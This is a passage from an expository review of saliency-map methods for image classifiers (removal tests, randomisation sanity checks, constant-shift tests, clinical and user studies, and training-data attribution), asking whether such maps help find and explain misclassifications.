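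Hooker and colleagues illustrate why the network needs retraining after inputs are removed, using artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carry any signal. They rank the twelve useless inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly as they remove the top-ranked inputs, so the ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy holds until 75% of the inputs are gone and only the useful ones are left to remove.

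But all 16 inputs in these data also share a common source of noise. The fitted model can use the twelve "useless" inputs to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The model therefore depends on them, and the fall in accuracy without retraining correctly measures that dependence. ROAR measures which inputs contain information that some network could learn to use, but someone who wants to know why *this* network classified an 8 as a 3 is asking which pixels it depends on, including any that a better network would ignore.

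ROAR can't be run on a single image because it needs a whole altered training set, and its result is an average over every test image. The ImageNet network misclassified about 23% of the test photographs, but nobody knows whether the maps were better or worse for those.

### Removal tests in 2026

Researchers still use removal tests, often together with insertion tests, which start from an empty image and reveal regions in the order given by the map. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide each ImageNet photograph into about 64 regions and search for the order that restores the class score fastest. They report that such searches do much better than methods without a search, including the plain gradient.

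This is expected, because the search tries masked images and keeps whatever raises the score, which is close to what the test measures. A thorough search on a standard network also takes about 4,000 forward passes per photograph, far more than a gradient map needs.

The paper's separate results for three groups of images, labeled Correct, Cause and Repair, are more useful for studying errors. With the same search and the same network, ResNet-101, the area under the insertion curve was 0.84 for Correct, 0.74 for Cause and 0.55 for Repair. Most older tests report only a single average, which would have hidden this difference.

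Gu and colleagues also tried to correct errors directly. For 270 questions about pictures that a model had answered wrongly, they searched for one set of regions to show it that would produce the right answer. They succeeded in 255 cases, or 94%. This comes much closer to explaining an error than a deletion curve does, but a search over many masks can succeed without finding the cause. If a model wrongly claims to see a dog, hiding most of the picture may be enough to change its answer to no. The experiment also doesn't show that a gradient map would have found the same regions, because the masks came from the search.

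### Scrambling the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. For example, an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, draws a neat outline of any digit without using a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests to detect such maps.

The model-randomisation test replaces trained weights with random ones and draws the saliency map again. The cascading version scrambles one layer after another, starting at the output, until no trained weights remain. Another version scrambles only one layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on the trained weights that were replaced.

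The label-randomisation test trains a network on shuffled labels, so an image of an 8 may be labelled 2 or 5. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled training labels, though it could only guess on new images. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't reflect the relation between digits and labels.

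Both tests used MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and the first also used ImageNet. The plain gradient passed both tests because its maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed the first because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. In one example, it produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray for a trained network and for one with completely random weights.

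Passing the test with scrambled weights shows that gradient maps generally depend on the trained weights, but not that the map of one misread digit has found the cause of the error. The convolutional network in the MNIST experiment was 99.2% accurate, so it misread only about 80 of the 10,000 test digits, and the results almost entirely describe correct classifications. Failing would be more informative, because a map that looks the same for a random network cannot explain a mistake that the random network would not be expected to make.

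### Signs and similarity scores

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps using rank correlation, which depends only on how the pixels rank by value. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They calculated it for both signed and absolute maps, and for some methods the two correlations differed sharply.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The absolute correlation stayed well above zero, and on ImageNet a person could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers were random. Both methods multiply by the image, which keeps blank pixels at zero whatever the weights, so the absolute map still shows the digit even though random weights mix up the signs.

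Absolute values can also hide a change in the plain gradient. In the four-pixel network, the output weights of h1 and h2 for class 3 are 2 and −1. If scrambling turns them into −2 and 1, the gradient goes from (2, 2, −2, −1) to (−2, −2, 2, 1). The correlation between the two signed maps is −1, but the absolute map is (2, 2, 2, 1) for both networks. Ink at a and b now lowers the score for class 3 instead of raising it, and neither the absolute nor the squared map shows this change.

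Even an untrained convolutional network can produce a gradient map in which the digit is visible. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 kernel over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the image border, a pixel's derivative is the sum of the kernel weights that connect it to active ReLU units. In blank areas of the image, these units are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. Along a stroke, some units are active and others are not, so the derivatives vary. An outline in the map of a misread 8 is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about 8s.

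### The dispute over what scrambling measures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorts the test. An MNIST image contains one digit and nothing else. If a random network's map highlights the digit and the trained network's map does too, both may be right, and their similarity tells us nothing about the method. They express the effect of training on the map as an average over tasks:

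Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x)

S is the map, x is the image, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. Adebayo and colleagues considered only the usual tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld designed new tasks for testing saliency maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete digits. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, the maps highlighted the object that mattered for the task and looked different from the maps of a random network. This was true for both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer the gradient.

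Yona and Greenfeld's experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, so it shouldn't be rejected outright, although this evidence comes from looking at example maps. The finding helps much less with a misread digit from the ordinary ten-class task. On that task, as they accept, a trained network's guided map looks about the same as a random network's, so it can't show what went wrong in the trained network.

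Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, raise a different objection, which counts against the gradient and starts from two conflicting results. The gradient does well and guided backpropagation does badly when they scramble the network, but when they blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the score fell considerably faster with guided backpropagation than with the gradient.

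They trace part of the contradiction to noise. SSIM, the similarity measure mentioned earlier, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is tiny. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their low similarity after scrambling partly reflects that noise.

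Scrambling the top of a network also leaves much of it intact. In the four-pixel network, random output weights u and v for h1 and h2 give the gradient (u, u, 2v, v). Whatever the weights, the gradients for a and b stay equal and the gradient for c stays twice that for d, because the lower layer hasn't changed. A correct map should keep these features. Binder and colleagues add that strongly active units tend to keep dominating the output. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of units, one at least ten times as active as the other. By their theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a positive sum after random reweighting is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, scrambling one layer may barely change the class scores.

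They advise treating scrambling as a pass-or-fail check and not ranking methods by how much the map changes. This seems right. The gradient passes, but its wide margin over other methods is not evidence that it gives a better explanation.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambles the layers of an image classifier called HiT and finds that HiT's maps, which are not gradient maps, change a great deal. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a map of random dots would change just as much.

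Scrambling is still a useful control for a single misread digit. An investigator who sees a bright run of pixels on the left of the faint 8 can scramble the weights several times and draw the margin map for 3 and 8 each time. If the same run keeps appearing, the image and the layout of the network are enough to produce it. If it appears only with the trained weights, training contributes to it, and it is worth adding ink there to see whether the network's answer changes.

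### Adding a constant to every pixel

Another test changes how the image is stored without changing the network's behaviour. According to Hooker and colleagues, Kindermans and colleagues proposed in 2017 to check whether factors that play no part in the decision can alter the map. In the constant-shift test, the factor is a fixed number added to the pixels, which the first layer's biases cancel.

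Suppose we add 1 to every pixel of the four-pixel image, turning (1, 0.8, 0, 0.2) into (2, 1.8, 1, 1.2). Changing the bias of h1 from −1 to −3 and that of h2 from −0.1 to −3.1 cancels the shift, and h3 needs no change because it uses the difference between two pixels. Every hidden unit and both scores then have the same values as before.

| Map for class 3 | Original image | Shifted image |
|---|---|---|
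| Gradient | (2, 2, −2, −1) | (2, 2, −2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1.6, 0, −0.2) | (4, 3.6, −2, −1.2) |

The gradient passes because adding a constant doesn't affect a rate of change. Gradient times input fails because it depends on which value stands for "no ink". The blank pixel c goes from irrelevant to strongly negative, although the digit, the network's calculation and its mistake stay the same. The gradient still changes when a program inverts or stretches the pixel scale.

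## Whether maps help to find and explain errors

A map can pass all of these tests and still not help anyone find or explain an error. A bright patch in an odd place might be a sign that the prediction is wrong, and once the error is known, the map might help to explain it. Finding errors is harder, because the margin map can't be used until the true class is known.

### Looking for errors in chest X-rays

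Developers of medical image classifiers often show a heatmap beside each prediction, assuming that a doctor will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They used X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States to train a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

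For each X-ray, the networks classified each of up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, as present or absent. Chapagai and colleagues call each "present" result a flag. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital.

They used three kinds of map, none of them a plain gradient. Grad-CAM was the main one. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. SHAP estimates how much each pixel contributes compared with a set of reference images. They summarised each map by its "anatomical enrichment":

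E = (share of the map's brightness inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers half the image and holds 80% of the map's brightness, E is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map gives an E of 1. If maps reveal errors, correct flags should have a higher E than wrong ones.

The obvious rival is the network's own confidence, measured here by how far the score lies from the threshold for reporting a finding. The first two rows below give the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row shows what happened when they added enrichment to a detector that already used confidence and the network's agreement with itself on a mirrored copy of the X-ray. They fitted this detector on NIH patients only. All the figures are for the convolutional network and Grad-CAM:

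| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was useless at two of the three sites, and in Hanoi, where it was informative, it made the combined detector worse. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those whose maps were more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi such flags were more often right, so the detector used enrichment in the wrong direction there. Refitting the detector on Hanoi cases corrected the direction but did not clearly improve it. For the transformer, enrichment scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at every site, and adding it changed the detector's score by less than 0.005.

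The reversal probably comes more from the mix of findings at each hospital than from the maps. Within single findings, enrichment was close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi. The NIH labels also came from written reports and contain mistakes, so some of the flags counted as wrong there may have been correct.

A doctor would notice the difference between filtering flags by confidence and filtering them by enrichment. Keeping the more confident half of the Hanoi flags cut the share of wrong ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it only to 50.3%. At NIH, filtering by enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%.

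Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false flag comes from strong evidence for the finding, which lies in the chest just as it does for a correct flag. Their enrichment measure is also coarse. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment below 1, and a map that marks the wrong lung can score as well as one that marks the correct lung. A finer test compares the map's brightest point with outlines drawn by radiologists. The point fell inside the outline for only 57.5% of findings, against 88.8% for other radiologists. But this test can't warn of errors on a new X-ray, because there is no outline to compare with.

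Maps gave some information about findings that the network missed. They were more concentrated for missed findings than for correctly rejected ones, which suggests near misses, where the evidence was in the right place but too weak to cross the threshold. Confidence already captured most of this information. Adding enrichment improved detection by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi for the convolutional network, but only after refitting with labelled cases from each site. Chapagai and colleagues would rather use those cases to adjust the thresholds.

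In their data, the convolutional network's detection rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford. The network still ranked the X-rays reasonably well by how likely they were to show edema, but its threshold no longer suited the new hospital. Someone could study the map of one missed case for a long time without learning this.

These results do not carry over directly to pixel gradients. DenseNet-121 averages a 10 by 10 grid of features and then takes a weighted sum, so its Grad-CAM map, before negative values are removed, adds up to a fixed multiple of the class score minus a constant. The map therefore breaks down by location the evidence that the score already summarises. A pixel gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, so it could in principle contain information that the score lacks.

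SHAP is the closest method here to a pixel gradient, because Chapagai and colleagues estimated it by averaging gradients between reference X-rays and the one being explained. On samples of up to 500 X-rays per site, its enrichment for the convolutional network was 0.454 at NIH and 0.556 in Hanoi. A plain gradient would probably not do much better.

### Wrong and right predictions side by side

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) tested a network that classifies photographs of celebrities as bald or as having black, blond, brown or gray hair. It was right for about 87% of test photographs. They randomly picked two validation photographs that the network classified correctly and two that it got wrong, and mapped each with four methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The maps generally highlighted the hair in the correctly classified photographs, but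 all four methods highlighted mainly eyes, noses and mouths in the misclassified ones.

Two errors, judged by eye, are not enough to show that the network went wrong because it used the face instead of the hair. Brightness in a map is also relative, so the face would stand out if the network's response to the hair had merely gone flat, as it does for a heavily inked stroke. A better test would be to outline the hair in a few hundred photographs and compare how much of each map falls on it for right and wrong answers. Recolouring the hair but not the face would then show whether the network had stopped responding to the hair.

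Kroeger and Bindschaedler's own method sorts the network's activity at several layers into clusters, then groups the images that pass through the same sequence of clusters. The network labelled everyone in one group blond. Most were women with dark-blond hair against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, but several people had brown hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler think background colour and gender most likely misled the network. In a smaller group, four of the eight photographs counted as errors, but those four showed very light brown hair, so the labels may be wrong. A gradient map can't reveal either pattern because it covers only one photograph.

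In *BarkNet-Lite*, Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of bark. It misclassified 88 of 2,149 test photographs. When they drew Grad-CAM maps of misclassified photographs for both the true and the predicted species, the two maps highlighted the same patch of bark. They conclude that the network finds the relevant bark but can't tell the species apart.

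The probabilities support the maps. Across all 88 errors, the network gave the wrong species an average probability of 0.55 and the true species 0.20. The true species ranked second in about three quarters of cases. The most common confusions also make sense. For example, the network mistook 10 of 104 lychee photographs for *Monoon longifolium*, and both trees can have smooth, dark grey-brown bark.

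The maps add little to this. They have only 7 by 7 cells, too few to show individual cracks in the bark, so two maps can highlight the same cell even when the network uses different details inside it. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so it can't show that something in a patch favours one species and counts against the other.

Absolute gradient maps for two classes can both be bright at a pixel that affects the classes in opposite ways. In the four-pixel network, the maps for 3 and 8 are both bright at c, but the derivatives there are −2 and 6, so increasing c lowers the score for 3 and raises the score for 8.

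### What people do with the maps

A map might still help a person in ways that a summary number misses. Shen and Huang (2020) tested this in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* They showed 150 online crowd workers misclassified images with their correct labels and asked them to pick the wrong label that the classifier had given. Some workers also saw visual interpretations of the classifier's decision. These lowered the workers' average accuracy by roughly 10%, although they should have made guessing easier if they explained the errors.

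One possible reason is that a highlighted object fits many labels equally well. Users can't tell from a bright patch on a bird's body which wrong species the network chose, and the patch may draw their attention away from details that would help them tell. Elisha and colleagues argue that users rarely want to know only "why this class?", the question most maps address. However, guessing a label is a different task from finding the cause of an error, since someone investigating a misread digit already knows which wrong label the network gave.

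*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) asked people to judge whole models, some of them defective. The participants failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels. In the later experiment with planted cues, maps also did not lead people to reject a faulty dog classifier. Relying on labels is sensible when they are visibly wrong, but it fails when a model gives right answers for bad reasons, which is when a map would be most useful.

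Experts may not do much better. Chapagai and colleagues report that, in a randomised study of clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a heatmap protects people from a network's mistakes. They provide less evidence about the careful use of a signed map, where a person forms a hypothesis about a stroke and tests it by editing the digit. Researchers could easily test this use directly by giving people misread digits, showing half of the people the margin map, letting everyone add or erase one stroke, and counting how often the network's answer becomes correct.

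### Borrowing parts from correctly classified images

A gradient map doesn't show what a realistic correction would look like. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, take the correction from other images. They start from the complaint that maps often highlight the whole bird whether the network names the species correctly or not. Their method works on the grid of features in the network's last convolutional layer:

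1. Run the misclassified image and 20 correctly classified images through the network and keep their features.
2. Weaken the features around each position in turn and record how far the prediction falls, which estimates that position's contribution.
3. Take the position that contributes most in the misclassified image and replace its features with similar ones from a correctly classified image, choosing a replacement that also raises the probability of the true class.
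4. Repeat until the network gives the right answer, or give up after 100 replacements.
5. Compare the features before and after to find the regions that favoured the wrong class and those that favour the right one.

In one example, the network had labelled a cactus wren as a roadrunner. The comparison marked the head as favouring "roadrunner" and the feet as favouring "cactus wren" after the correction. This is much more specific than a bright patch over the whole bird. The method also stops only when the network's answer is right, so it doesn't depend on a linear prediction.

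Zhang and colleagues compared their maps with others by deleting and restoring the highlighted regions of bird photographs. With one of their networks, their maps had a restoration score (higher is better) of 43.0, against 36.4 for Grad-CAM and 35.4 for integrated gradients. They did not include the plain gradient in the comparison. These scores show that the highlighted regions matter to the network's prediction of a class, but they don't show that those regions caused an error.

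Like the deletion tests, the method may work poorly when a stroke is missing, because it starts with the features that contribute most to the wrong prediction. In the four-pixel network, it would start with the shared strokes at a and b instead of the blank pixel c. Features in a deep layer also reflect the area around them, so those in a real network might represent the gap better than this example suggests.

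The replacements happen inside the network, so there is no edited photograph to inspect. Many replacements could produce a mixture of features that no real bird would cause. An explanation that needs one or two replacements is therefore more convincing than one that needs fifty.

### Tracing an error to the training images

Neither a gradient map nor a borrowed region shows where the network learned its mistake. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* looks for the answer in the training set. For every training image, it compares two gradients of the loss, taken with respect to the network's weights θ:

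S = cos(∇_θ L(test image), ∇_θ L(training image))

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A small training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image if S is positive, but would make the error worse if S is negative. The method then differentiates S with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a saliency map of the training image instead of the test image.

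Suppose the training set contained an exact copy of the faint 8, labelled as a 3. If 3 and 8 were the only classes, both loss gradients would be multiples of the margin's gradient, but with opposite signs. S would be −1, its lowest possible value, and the copy would go to the top of the list of harmful images. But its saliency map would be blank, because S is at its minimum and its derivative with respect to every pixel is therefore zero.

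The paper applies the method to a photograph of a sheep that a network had labelled a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog. This suggests where the error came from, which no map of the test image could do.

To check the maps, the researchers kept only the highest-ranked pixels of a training image, took one more training step on it and measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. But they ran this check only on helpful training images, and explaining an error depends on the harmful ones. Taking one extra step also differs from retraining the network without the image.

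In a second experiment, the researchers added a red square to the training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep in the test image, which had no square. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their maps highlighted the square.

According to the paper, methods that analyse only the test image can't reveal the missing square. This is true of contribution maps but not necessarily of pixel gradients, which can be large where something is absent, as at pixel c. A gradient map of the misclassified sheep might be bright in the empty corner, unless the network's response there is flat. The experiment didn't test this, because it applied only Grad-CAM to the test image.

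For the faint 8, the method could find training images of faint 8s mislabelled as 3s, or real 3s that resemble the faint 8. It would have more trouble if the training set contained too few faint 8s, because it can only rank images in that set.
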